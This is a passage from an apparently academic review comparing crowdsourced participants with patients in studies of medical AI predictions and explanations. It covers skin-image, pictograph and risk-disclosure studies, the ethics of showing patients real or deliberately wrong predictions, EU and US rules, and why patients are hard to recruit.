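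The result was similar even though the two samples differed widely in age and education. Only 5% of the Mechanical Turk workers were 55 or older, compared with 51% of the hospital participants. About 54% of the workers had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with 34% of the hospital participants.

Education was clearly related to scores at the hospital, where people with no more than a high school education did worse than those with a bachelor's or master's degree. Education had no significant effect among the Mechanical Turk workers, so giving more weight to less educated workers would probably have done little to lower the crowdsourced scores to the hospital's level. Herman and colleagues' health survey likewise suggested that less educated workers are not typical of people with similar education.

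The evidence that the two groups gained equally is weaker than it appears from the table. The test for a difference between the gains gave a p-value of 0.89, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.38 to 0.44 standard deviations. The gains could therefore differ by eight or nine percentage points in test scores in either direction, which is as much as the whole benefit of NoteAid. The study showed that NoteAid helped, but it was too small to show that it helped both groups equally.

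We can be more confident that it helped the hospital group at all. A rough calculation that uses the published averages, and not the Mechanical Turk data, puts the group's gain between 3 and 14 percentage points.

Whether the gains were equal also depends on the measure. NoteAid added slightly more correct answers at the hospital, but it removed about 30% of the Mechanical Turk workers' errors and 23% of the hospital participants' errors. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* explains that, in general, a characteristic can be an effect modifier for a difference but not for a ratio, or vice versa.

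The two halves of the study also differed in procedure. At the hospital, a computer randomly assigned each person to a version as they started. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers first collected 100 responses without NoteAid and then opened a second task with it, so the two sets of workers may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out. Research staff watched the hospital participants, while the Mechanical Turk workers were unsupervised and had to pass attention checks.

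Nobody in either group was reading their own notes. Most of the hospital participants were real patients, but they learned nothing new about their health from the test, so the result is little evidence about the effects of fear or unwelcome predictions. The study also excluded people who couldn't read English or weren't comfortable with a tablet. The NoteAid result is therefore good evidence that a gain in comprehension can hold across large differences in age and education, but the study did not test whether a comparison holds across differences in predicted risk.

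### Pictures that passed online and failed in person

In another comparison, the crowdsourced results would have led to some wrong decisions. Kuang, Argo and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Pictograph Recognition*, tested 486 pictures meant to illustrate the instructions heart patients receive when they leave hospital. Participants saw a picture beside an incomplete sentence and filled in the missing words. Reviewers scored each answer from 1 (incorrect) to 4 (correct).

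The researchers recruited 150 Mechanical Turk workers and 150 people at the University of Utah Hospital. Of the hospital group, 100 were recruited around the cafeteria, which patients, visitors and staff all use, and the other 50 worked in the hospital's Environmental Services Department, so this was not specifically a patient sample. The hospital group was still more varied than the online one. About a third had a first language other than English, compared with 7% online.

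The Mechanical Turk workers did better on 379 of the 486 pictures. After adjustment for age, sex, race, ethnicity, education and first language, they still scored 0.18 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.28). The unadjusted gap seems to be nearly 0.4 points, so these characteristics explain roughly half of it. Weighting on the same characteristics would presumably have left much of the other half.

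Kuang and colleagues sorted the pictures by how they convey meaning. A direct picture shows the thing itself, such as a thermometer. An arbitrary one uses a convention, such as a red X for "no", and an indirect one uses an association, such as a cactus for "dry".

| Type of picture | Average score online | Average score at the hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.45 | 3.20 | 0.25 |
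| Arbitrary | 3.35 | 3.09 | 0.26 |
| Indirect | 3.18 | 2.77 | 0.41 |
| Indirect and arbitrary combined | 3.04 | 2.56 | 0.48 |

The four types came in the same order in both groups, so a designer who only wanted to know which type works best could have relied on the online sample. But direct pictures beat the combined type by 0.41 points online and by 0.64 at the hospital, so the crowdsourced study underestimated this advantage by about a third.

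The researchers had decided that any picture scoring below 2.67 needed a redesign. The combined type averaged well above that threshold online but below it at the hospital. Testing only online would have meant approving many pictures that people at the hospital did not understand. The largest differences were mostly for abstract ideas such as "difficulty sleeping", where the difficulty is harder to draw than a sleeping person.

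Some of the difference between the online and hospital groups may come from the procedure rather than the people. The online form required an answer to every question, even a guess, while the hospital participants filled in their forms by hand. The researchers also admitted only workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, which is given to people with a record of accurate work. A less selective online sample might have been closer to the hospital group.

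Other researchers have compared crowdsourced participants with the public rather than with patients. *Effect of Physician Gender and Race on Simulated Patients' Ratings* describes a trial in which people read about an emergency department visit as if they were the patient. The researchers first ran it on Mechanical Turk, then repeated it with an online sample that matched the US census on several characteristics. They note that earlier social experiments had found similar effects on Mechanical Turk and in nationally representative samples.

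That is encouraging for researchers studying the public, but it addresses only one of the differences between crowdsourced participants and patients. The researchers in this trial even excluded people with a history of cancer or abdominal surgery, because they would have found the story's harmless diagnosis less believable.

### Lay people and physicians judging skin images

A much larger study of actual AI explanations found that lay people and physicians responded to them differently. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 623 lay people (average age 33) through Prolific and Facebook groups, and 153 primary care physicians. They published the final version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

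Participants looked at 12 images of skin and gave a diagnosis with and without the help of an AI system. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation by a language model.

The lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. The language model's explanations produced the largest average improvement, but they looked better than they otherwise would have because the AI was right for ten of the twelve images.

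| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |
| Advantage of the explanation | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 |

The formula for risk groups also works when the groups are right and wrong predictions: 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = +2.9. If the other numbers stayed the same, the explanation would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. People might notice that a bad system is often wrong and rely on it less, but a researcher who applies a crowdsourced result in a clinic still has to check how often the AI is right there, as well as who the patients are.

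These differences are also uncertain. The four kinds of help did not differ significantly in their overall effect on accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the additional harm from the language model's explanations was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035).

The order was reversed among the physicians, who improved most with the prediction alone, by about 26 percentage points, and least with the language model's explanation, by about 18, although this difference was not significant either (p = 0.27). Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their medical expertise.

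The physicians had a much harder task, however, so the two groups judged different materials. The lay people only had to decide whether an image showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. The physicians had to name the disease themselves and could list three possibilities. The researchers also gave the language model different instructions for each audience. Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments are "not directly comparable".

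The physicians may have seemed resistant to bad advice partly because their task was so hard. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, whereas the lay people started near 70%. Wrong predictions therefore had much less room to lower the physicians' accuracy.

To deal with this, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which makes a fairer comparison. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. This supports the conclusion about expertise, but the measure is imperfect because a student who couldn't have recognised the disease without help counts as deferential even if the AI's wrong answer didn't influence them.

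The order of information also mattered. Among physicians who received the language model's explanations, the share who were fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The experiment had eight versions, so this comparison is between groups of about 20 physicians, and the exact figure is unreliable. But it shows how a change in procedure could give two studies different results even with the same kind of participants.

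Columbia's summary of the study, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, applies the lay participants' results to patients who arrive at an appointment convinced by an AI's prediction. That may well happen, but the participants judged photographs of strangers' skin, half of which showed melanoma, after a short lesson on the disease.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the study's lead author, Orson Xu, thinks the two groups differ because clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use it to form an opinion. Patients might not behave like either group. Someone who has had a melanoma removed may already have an opinion about a new mole, though without a physician's training. They could be harder to mislead than a crowdsourced participant, or more easily convinced by an explanation that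 confirms their fear. The study did not test patients as a group, so we can't tell from its results.

### "Patients" who are lay people

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to turn SHAP values for diabetes and stroke predictions into separate texts for clinicians, data scientists and patients. Fifteen people rated the texts, five for each audience. The five raters described as patients were lay people without medical or technical backgrounds, and they did not need to have diabetes or a history of stroke to take part.

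Each person read six texts written for their own audience and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Rating | "Patients" | Data scientists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Usefulness | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Patients showed less trust than clinicians, but the groups read different texts. The patient version left out the values of the inputs, such as a person's blood sugar, and moved factors that people can change, such as weight, towards the top. The lower trust could come from differences between the readers, the missing numbers or the small sample. Asking each group to rate all three versions would have helped to separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the text.

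The "patients" also rated whether an explanation would help them understand "my health situation", but the cases came from two public datasets, so their answers are closer to those of people imagining that a result is their own. Five people are also too few to show whether a particular disease or level of risk makes a difference.

Musicco and colleagues report that their system's texts for patients ranked above those of every competing system, but three language models did the ranking in place of patients. The human raters saw only the new system's texts, so their ratings can't show whether even lay people would prefer those texts to the alternatives.

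## The ethics of showing patients AI predictions and explanations

Studies that show patients AI predictions about themselves, with explanations, would answer many questions that studies with lay raters leave open. But people who are ill, or likely to become ill, would learn something about their future from a model that may be wrong. Crowdsourced participants who read about an invented patient face hardly any such risk, which is one of the main ethical arguments for using them.

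### Possible harms and what researchers owe

A high predicted risk can distress people about an illness they never get. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 people a 30% risk, about 70 of them may worry about something that won't happen. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should decide which results count as high, who will talk to the people who receive them, and how soon. A support line helps, but it can't replace a clinician who knows the patient's history and can judge whether the prediction is believable.

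Some people would rather not know their risk. Researchers can respect this by asking for consent twice, once to take part and once to see the result. People who decline the second time can rate an explanation for an invented patient instead. Hiding only the percentage isn't enough, because a chart with six long red bars still reveals that the risk is high.

A low predicted risk can do harm too. Someone with chest pain who reads that their risk of a heart attack is 2% may wait another week before seeing a doctor. Every low result should therefore come with advice about symptoms that need medical attention whatever the model predicts. Researchers normally correct misunderstandings in a debriefing at the end of a study, but participants who leave early miss it.

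Patients may also change their treatment because of a model that nobody has validated. Suppose a heart failure patient sees a chart in which poor kidney values raise the predicted risk. Some standard heart failure drugs make those values slightly worse while helping patients live longer, so a patient who stopped taking them to improve the chart could die sooner. Researchers should first check the model's accuracy on similar patients. A clinician involved in the patient's care should then see each result before or with the patient.

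A fluent explanation can make a wrong prediction more dangerous. In the skin-image experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered lay people's accuracy more when a language model explained them. A clinician can catch medical errors in an explanation, but a medically sound explanation can still misdescribe what the model did, so someone also has to compare the text with the model's attribution values. Researchers can check a fixed set of texts in advance, but if a language model writes a new text for every patient, someone has to check each one before the patient sees it.

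Explanations that name smoking or weight may lead patients to blame themselves. An attribution value describes how a model used an input, and doesn't establish that a habit caused the patient's illness. But leaving habits out would be misleading and would remove factors that patients can change. It seems better to state plainly what the value means and to offer practical help, such as a referral to a stop-smoking service.

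Patients recruited in a hospital may mistake the study for part of their care, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. They may think that a doctor chose the explanation for their benefit, or that hearing nothing back means nothing is wrong. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main international statement of medical research ethics, requires researchers to tell patients which parts of their care belong to the research. If a patient depends on the doctor running the study, someone independent should ask for consent. The consent form should also make clear whether anyone will look at the patient's result and what they will do about it.

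### Reasons for using healthy participants

Woodcock and colleagues considered several of these harms when they planned their symptom-checker experiment. Running it with people who had symptoms would have required clinical trial procedures. The researchers thought that without a clinician supervising participants, they would need a symptom checker that was always right, and none exists. They also worried that taking part could make people anxious about their health.

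They therefore showed a video to people without symptoms and told them it wasn't tailored to their own health. A primary care doctor who had experience designing symptom checkers advised on the materials. They recruited only UK residents, because the UK has universal health care, and told everyone where to find clinical support if they became concerned.

These precautions are sensible for a video but are a weaker argument against testing on patients. The demand for perfect accuracy applies only when no clinician is supervising. Doctors and laboratory tests are sometimes wrong too, and supervision exists partly to catch their mistakes.

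Freeman and colleagues call for tests on people receiving real COVID-19 results, with ethical approval and support. They also advise against calling a result "your risk", because the figure describes a group of similar people and not one individual. They suggest "risk result" or "risk level" instead, which could make a high figure sound less final.

### How much distress researchers have measured

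Researchers who gave people real results have found less distress than these precautions might suggest. For *Psychological impact of providing women with personalised 10-year breast cancer risk estimates*, French, Southworth and colleagues (2018) surveyed women who had attended routine breast screening in Greater Manchester and agreed to have their risk estimated. Their letters gave a risk category, and a leaflet explained what it meant and how to reduce the risk.

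The researchers sent questionnaires to 2,138 women. Of the 765 who replied, 468 had received their results around three months earlier and 297 were still waiting. Among those still waiting, 20% scored above a cut-off for anxiety disorder, compared with 11% of those who had their results.

Anxiety varied with the result. About 18% of the women at moderate risk (5% to 7.99% over ten years) were above the cut-off, compared with about 8% of those at average or below-average risk. But women with the worst results were no more anxious than women who were still waiting for theirs. Women who had their results worried slightly more about cancer in particular than those who were waiting.

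This doesn't show that telling women their risk makes them calmer, because waiting for a result may itself cause anxiety. French and colleagues recommend that future studies use a comparison group of women offered ordinary screening. They also didn't assign women to the groups at random. The women whose estimates included genetic data were 62 on average, while those waiting were 52. The researchers adjusted for age, weight and deprivation, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

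Misunderstanding seems to have been a bigger problem than distress. When women chose the statement that best described their result, 23% picked "I definitely do not have breast cancer", which no risk estimate can establish. Perhaps some confused their risk estimate with their mammogram result. Another 11% thought they were likely to develop the disease, although nobody in the study had a ten-year risk as high as 8%. These 11% were also more anxious.

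Learning that their risk was below average didn't seem to make women careless about screening. Their intention to go to their next mammogram averaged 4.6 to 4.7 on a five-point scale, about the same as for similar women who were waiting. The researchers didn't record attendance, which may have been lower than these intentions suggest.

French and colleagues excluded the women with most reason to be upset, those with a risk of 8% or more, because they had already been offered individual consultations by telephone or in person. The consultations were a good way to treat these women, but excluding them left a gap in the evidence. Only 36% of the women surveyed replied, and distressed women may have been more or less likely to do so. Most women in the wider project had also asked for their results, though about 5% had not, which shows that some people don't want to know.

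A Finnish trial avoided the problem of unmatched groups but addressed a narrower question. In *Psychosocial Effects of Receiving Genome-Wide Polygenic Risk Information Concerning Type 2 Diabetes*, Halmesvaara, Vornanen and colleagues (2022) describe how 3,177 people were to receive their ten-year risks of type 2 diabetes and coronary heart disease through a website. The estimates for a randomly chosen half used only traditional factors such as weight, cholesterol and smoking. The estimates for the rest also used genetic data, and these participants saw a separate graph of their genetic risk.

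In the trial, adding genetic information to a risk estimate did not, on average, cause further distress. The level of risk mattered more, as the averages for diabetes show. Because everyone received a risk estimate, the trial can't show whether telling people their risk is worse than not telling them.

| Reaction | Low risk (below 7.5%) | Very high risk (above 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about traditional risk factors (1–7) | 2.8 | 4.0 |
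| Upset (1–5) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Sad (1–5) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Guilty (1–5) | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Even the higher averages are fairly low, since 1 on the five-point scale means "very little or not at all". But an average of 1.9 could mean that nearly everyone was slightly upset or that a few people were very upset, and a support plan has to allow for the second possibility.

The results for guilt are relevant to explanations that name habits. People at very high risk of diabetes felt guiltier than people at high or low risk. In the diabetes analysis, people who learned that their genes contribute to their risk had the same average guilt score, 1.6, as people who did not. Both groups also received lifestyle advice, which may have kept their attention on their habits.

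Only 1,368 participants completed the questionnaire after seeing their results. People with a high risk of heart disease made up 22% of those randomised but only 14% of those who finished. Most of this drop happened before anyone had seen a result, so distress can't explain it. Still, it left fewer high-risk people to study. By a rough calculation, each group contained only about 50 people with a very high diabetes risk. Halmesvaara and colleagues also excluded people who already had the disease being analysed and carriers of certain gene variants linked to heart disease or blood clots.

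Both studies mainly concern people who felt well and learned their ten-year risk. A heart failure patient told of a 41% risk of becoming seriously worse is in a very different position. The studies also tested risk results accompanied by general information, not AI explanations. They are good evidence against refusing all research with real predictions, but provide little guidance on what a very ill person can bear to read.

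The share of people at high risk gives researchers an idea of how much support to plan for. In the wider breast screening project, 3.2% of women were at high risk, which would mean about 19 people in a study of 600. At the Finnish threshold for heart disease, 22% were at high risk, or 132 people in a study of that size. One doctor could telephone 19 people in an afternoon or two, but researchers would need to budget for calls to 132.

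### Deliberately wrong predictions

People who know that some predictions are wrong will look out for mistakes, so the simplest way to measure over-trust is not to warn them. The results could be valuable. If Xu and colleagues had shown only correct predictions in the skin-image experiment, they would have seen that the language model's explanations helped people but not that they did harm when the predictions were wrong. Real systems will make such mistakes anyway, often with no researcher there to correct them.

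The objections are much stronger when the wrong prediction concerns the patient's own health. A patient may cancel an appointment or frighten their family before the researcher reveals the truth. People sometimes keep believing false feedback even after learning that someone made it up, an effect psychologists call belief perseverance. A patient who discovers that a hospital invented a result may also doubt the next real one.

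Deceit can also wrong people without harming them. PREPARED, a research ethics project, made this point in its comments on the draft of the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, and the final text recognises that vulnerable participants can be wronged as well as harmed. On this view, correcting a participant's false belief in a debriefing doesn't justify having created it.

Psychologists have nevertheless long accepted some deception about health. Ditto and Lopez, for example, let people believe they might have a nonexistent enzyme deficiency. Researchers can also conceal a study's purpose without giving participants false information about themselves. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) told 500 Prolific participants that the study was about general attitudes to using AI for health information, when it was actually testing different warnings about AI's risks.

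After the experiment, Zhou and colleagues explained its purpose and design and gave everyone the complete risk information. They also warned that professionals had not validated the example chatbot conversations, and listed places to find reliable information and support. This is a good model for a debriefing, though the experiment left relatively little to undo.

Researchers can usually study over-trust without lying to patients about themselves. They can show wrong predictions about invented patients, or real mistakes that the model made on old cases with known outcomes. They can also tell participants that some predictions will be wrong without saying which. This warning probably makes participants more careful than they would be in ordinary use, so the study may underestimate over-trust, but that is better than deceiving them.

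Showing a patient a false prediction about their own health is very hard to justify. Showing a false explanation of a correct prediction is only slightly easier to justify, because it could lead the patient to work on the wrong habit or ignore the right symptom.

### Comparison groups without an explanation

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to compare people who receive it with people who don't. The Declaration of Helsinki generally requires them to test a new treatment against the best proven one, but allows a group with no treatment if no proven one exists. Few AI explanations have a proven benefit for patients, so the comparison group usually isn't missing anything known to help. That group may be better off if the explanation is misleading.

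On the other hand, a patient who has just read "41%" wants to know why, and the researchers created that need by showing the prediction. If the prediction will influence treatment, the patient is also entitled to enough information to give informed consent, even when patients are randomly assigned to groups.

A reasonable compromise is to have a clinician talk with both groups as usual, explaining what the prediction means for treatment and answering questions, but show only one group the AI's explanation. The explanation will probably seem less effective than it would if compared with the prediction alone, but this comparison is more useful because it tests whether the explanation adds anything to ordinary care.

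Researchers can also give the comparison group the explanation after the last questionnaire. Women waiting for their breast cancer results were anxious, which is a reason to keep the delay short, although they had waited for years and a study participant might wait 20 minutes. The delay is not acceptable if patients have to make a decision in the meantime.

### Whether exclusion protects patients

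An ethics committee that rejects a study on patients prevents any harm the study would have caused, but patients will see AI explanations anyway. Zhou and colleagues cite a poll in which 32% of US adults had used general-purpose chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. Hospitals and app developers can also introduce explanations that nobody has tested on patients.

A misleading explanation in a study of 60 patients affects at most 60 people, who are supervised and debriefed afterwards, while the same explanation in a popular app could affect thousands before anyone noticed. Researchers have rarely tested explanations on patients, so testing too little seems a greater danger than testing too much.

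This argument works only if the research improves care. A study of eight patients that can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one exposes them to risk without any benefit. If a company intends to release its product whatever the results, its study protects nobody. It also makes sense to keep patients out of early tests, because a chart that confuses healthy people will probably confuse patients too.

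Ethics committees should ask what researchers in a particular study can learn only from patients. Crowdsourced participants can show them that a label is unreadable or that most people misunderstand a sentence, but not how someone with heart failure reacts to a prediction that their own heart is getting worse. If nobody studies that reaction before the product is released, the first patients to use it will be taking part in an experiment they didn't agree to.

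### Crowdsourced participants who receive real results

Crowdsourced studies avoid these problems only when the predictions are about someone else. Participants who enter their own data may learn that they have a high predicted risk of cancer in a study that has no clinician, and they may not have a regular doctor either. Patients recruited in a clinic can at least ask someone there about the result.

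Anonymity makes support harder to provide. A researcher who knows a participant only by a platform ID can send a message but can't call them or inform their doctor. The ID doesn't guarantee privacy either. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) points out that a Mechanical Turk ID is linked to the worker's name, email address and bank account, so it counts as identifiable private information.

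In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) describe a similar lack of support among crowd workers who review violent or otherwise disturbing content for AI companies. Unlike employed content moderators, who may get training and mental health support, these workers often work alone. Participants who are shown a health prediction are just as alone, though the stress they face is of a different kind.

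Warnings help, and Prolific lets researchers mark a study as sensitive and add details. But Qian and colleagues note that some warnings may make people more anxious beforehand, and that researchers may fear putting participants off. In a study of AI explanations, a clear warning could drive away the most anxious people, whose reactions would be especially informative. Researchers have to accept that loss, because people must know they will get a real result before they can consent to it.

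Some participants may ignore a warning because they need the money. US research rules list economically disadvantaged people among the groups that may need additional protection, and Shmueli and colleagues warn that researchers using Mechanical Turk can easily recruit such people without realising it. Participants who decide not to see their result should therefore be able to stop without losing their pay.

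Recruiting more people at high risk solves a statistical problem but worsens the ethical one. To find them, the researcher screens a platform's members and so calculates a high risk for people who may know nothing about it. They could then learn of it by accident from an invitation to "a study for people at high risk of diabetes".

Before the screening, the researcher should state whether participants will learn their results. If the model is well validated and the disease is treatable, withholding a high result is hard to defend. If the model is experimental, sharing the result may do more harm than good, so it may be better to screen people by age or known risk factors, which tells them nothing new.

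A crowdsourced study that shows real predictions should use a validated model, recruit only where participants can get medical care, and give them the name of a clinician they can contact. Woodcock and colleagues took some of these precautions even though their study used only a video. Researchers elsewhere have often paid less attention to ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers that used crowd workers at three language technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, and only 14 mentioned approval or exemption by an ethics board. Most of those studies were unrelated to health, but they show how easily researchers come to see participants as a workforce.

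### Current rules

Ethics committees and journals rely on the Declaration of Helsinki, although it is not a law. Under the 2024 version, vulnerability can depend on circumstances and change over time. A cardiac patient may be vulnerable on the day of a frightening diagnosis, but not necessarily in every study. Researchers must weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable people against the harm of including them, and give those who take part suitable support and protection.

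The conditions are stricter for people in particularly vulnerable situations. The research must respond to their health needs, and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers may include them only if the study can't be done with a less vulnerable group, or if excluding them would maintain or worsen their disadvantages. This supports testing basic readability with crowdsourced participants and testing reactions to serious predictions with patients.

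The main regulation in the United States is the Common Rule, which formally covers government-funded research, though almost all universities apply it to their other research too. Shmueli and colleagues explain that asking people what they think usually counts as collecting information about them. Crowdsourced participants who rate an explanation are therefore probably human subjects under the rule, even if the researcher never learns their names.

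The rule exempts many anonymous surveys. It also exempts brief, harmless interventions with adults, such as reading a vignette and answering questions, if they are unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. If researchers mislead participants about the nature or purpose of such an intervention, it is exempt only if the participants agreed in advance to be misled. The ethics board or an official chosen by the institution, not the researcher, decides whether a study is exempt.

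A study that isn't exempt may still qualify for a faster review if it poses no more than minimal risk, meaning that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations and tests. Showing patients a heart risk estimate from a well-known cholesterol-based calculator might meet this standard, since many people receive one at a check-up, but showing them a 30% risk of cancer from an experimental model probably would not.

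The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Testing in real-world conditions is an exception. Such testing means temporarily trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect reliable data and check that it meets the Act's requirements.

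Under the EU AI Act's *Article 60*, a company that wants to test a high-risk system in this way must meet several conditions:

- It must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, this counts as approval unless national law rules that out.
- It must register the test.
- It may test for no longer than necessary and for at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.

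These conditions don't replace any ethics review that EU or national law requires. *Article 61* of the EU AI Act (2024) also requires participants to give free and informed consent before the test, after receiving clear information about its purpose, conditions and duration, and any inconvenience. They can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. This is only partly possible for an explanation shown to a patient, because the patient will still have read it even if a doctor disregards the prediction.

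Article 60 originally covered only systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out most medical AI. The 2026 amendment extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, which, as Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes, include medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Existing rules on testing these products still apply, so a company can't use Article 60 to avoid medical-device law.

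EU medical-device law covers software whose manufacturer intends it to predict or diagnose disease in individual patients. A study that assesses the safety or performance of such software on people is a clinical investigation, which has its own requirements. These rules would probably apply to a trial in which the software gives patients new predictions, but normally not to a test of whether readers understand a printed chart about an invented patient.

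US law similarly distinguishes software by who uses it. It excludes some programs that support health professionals' decisions from the definition of a medical device, but this exclusion doesn't cover programs that advise patients. Showing an explanation to patients instead of doctors can therefore change the software's legal status, even if the model stays the same. Both the Food and Drug Administration and an ethics board must approve a study of a device that poses a significant risk.

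Privacy law depends on where the data come from. The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. Researchers usually need a patient's written authorisation or a review board's waiver to get identifiable records from a hospital. HIPAA usually doesn't cover what a crowdsourced participant types into a university's survey. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers data from both sources if they can identify someone, and gives special protection to health data, including a person's disease risk.

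The table shows how these rules would probably apply to three kinds of study.

| Study | US ethics review | EU AI Act's testing rules | Medical-device law | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced participants rate an explanation for an invented patient | Often exempt, if the board agrees | Do not apply | Normally doesn't apply | EU law if participants are identifiable; HIPAA usually doesn't apply |
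| Crowdsourced participants see their own predictions | Review likely, especially if risks may be high | May apply if a company is testing a product for its intended use | May apply | EU law treats the predictions as health data; HIPAA usually doesn't apply |
| Patients see predictions from their medical records | Review needed | Likely to apply to a company's test in a clinic, but not to a system built solely for research | Likely to apply if the study assesses the software | EU law or HIPAA, depending on the country |

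## Recruiting patients, and study designs between the crowd and the clinic

Recruiting patients for a study can be slow, even after an ethics committee has approved it. In PRIMA-AI, a German trial that gave doctors AI predictions about people with failing kidney transplants, more than five months passed between approval and the first enrolment. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) report that they planned to enrol 122 patients but stopped at 76 after eight months because recruitment was slow and money was short. They had screened 325 patients and invited 115. Twenty-three of the 76 didn't complete the year: ten lost their transplant, two died, ten withdrew and the researchers lost contact with one.

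The online cancer trial on Prolific, by contrast, signed up about 15 times as many people in three days.

### Why patients are hard to recruit

Researchers usually need a clinic's staff to identify eligible patients, and each requirement for taking part shrinks the pool. PRIMA-AI was open to adults who had received a kidney transplant at least a year earlier, had poor kidney function, came to the centre regularly, could communicate in German and had not recently been in another trial. The hospital performs about 200 kidney transplants a year, so it could not have had thousands of candidates.

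Patients with rare conditions are even harder to recruit. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a city of a million people has about 100 patients, and a study of 60 would need more than half of them to take part. Researchers usually solve this by recruiting at several hospitals, which adds months of approvals and contracts.

Appointments can also interrupt studies run in a clinic. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of NoteAid in a Community Hospital Setting*, 14 of the 188 people who started the test in the waiting room never finished it because staff called them to their appointments. A 40-minute study would lose many more unless patients came early or stayed late.

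Language and device requirements exclude some of the people who most need a clear explanation. They can also unintentionally leave a study with too few participants. For *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) advertised an online survey through UK fertility support groups and got 13 responses, two of them from people with no experience of IVF. They attribute the low response partly to the survey's poor compatibility with mobile phones.

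Setting a fair payment is difficult. Ten dollars, the amount in the NoteAid study, is little for someone who is ill and has paid for parking. Some patient groups want much higher rates, and Gray, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research*, found studies that paid up to 100 Australian dollars for an interview. But a large sum can pressure people who need money to look at a prediction they would rather not see. Paying for time and travel at an ordinary hourly rate seems the best compromise in a clinic. Online, even modest payments attract people who don't have the disease.

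### Patient samples have biases too

Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, ran online focus groups about AI in heart care. They contacted 85 people through ResearchMatch, a US registry of over 140,000 volunteers who have agreed to hear about studies. Forty-three enrolled, and the researchers analysed the answers of 42 after excluding one person who kept going off topic.

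Of these 42 people, 34 (81%) had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of the US public and two-thirds of the Mechanical Turk workers in the health survey by Herman and colleagues. Twenty-four were under 45 and only five were 65 or older. Twenty-six said they were familiar or very familiar with AI. Stroud and colleagues had deliberately invited more people from ethnic groups underrepresented in medical research. This worked well, with 15 Black participants, but it did not address the imbalance in education.

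Participants also didn't need to have a heart condition, because a visit to a cardiologist or primary care doctor in the past three years was enough. Someone who had seen a doctor about a sprained ankle could qualify. The published table of participants' characteristics doesn't include diagnoses.

Thirty-three of the 42 participants thought that AI software in healthcare needs labels, and 31 considered it important that a doctor explain how an AI result had influenced a decision. But people who join a research registry and know something about AI may well want more information than most heart patients do. Stroud and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have had greater health and technological literacy than the public.

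Patients' level of education seems to vary greatly with how researchers recruit them. About 34% of the NoteAid hospital group had a bachelor's or master's degree, and 42% of the PRIMA-AI patients had a university degree or similar qualification. The figure was 81% in the registry sample, and all 11 people whom Sivaprasad and colleagues kept from the fertility support groups had degrees. These studies took place in different countries and some were very small, but the pattern is plausible because a researcher who approaches everyone in a waiting room meets people who would never have answered an advertisement.

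Some samples of "patients" come from crowdsourcing platforms. Lamb (2026), in *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, tested an app that rewrites doctors' notes in plain language. The 54 people in the "patient survey" were Prolific members, who only had to be adults and fluent in English. Of these, 74% reported at least one chronic condition, so the sample looks fairly similar to a group of patients, but Lamb doesn't say which conditions they had. Two-thirds had a university education.

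They read five invented notes, each beside the app's version, and preferred the app's version in 70% of responses. They answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly, but this score can't show that the app helped because everyone saw both versions. It also leaves almost no room for improvement.

The most informative result is that the adults least liked the app's two texts written for a child and a teenager. Their average preferences for these were 3.46 and 3.41 out of 5, compared with 4.07 to 4.30 for the texts aimed at adults. Lamb suggests that adults found the simplified style unsuitable, perhaps even patronising. If so, their ratings are weak evidence of whether a 14-year-old with migraine would like the text.

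### Designs that start from a platform

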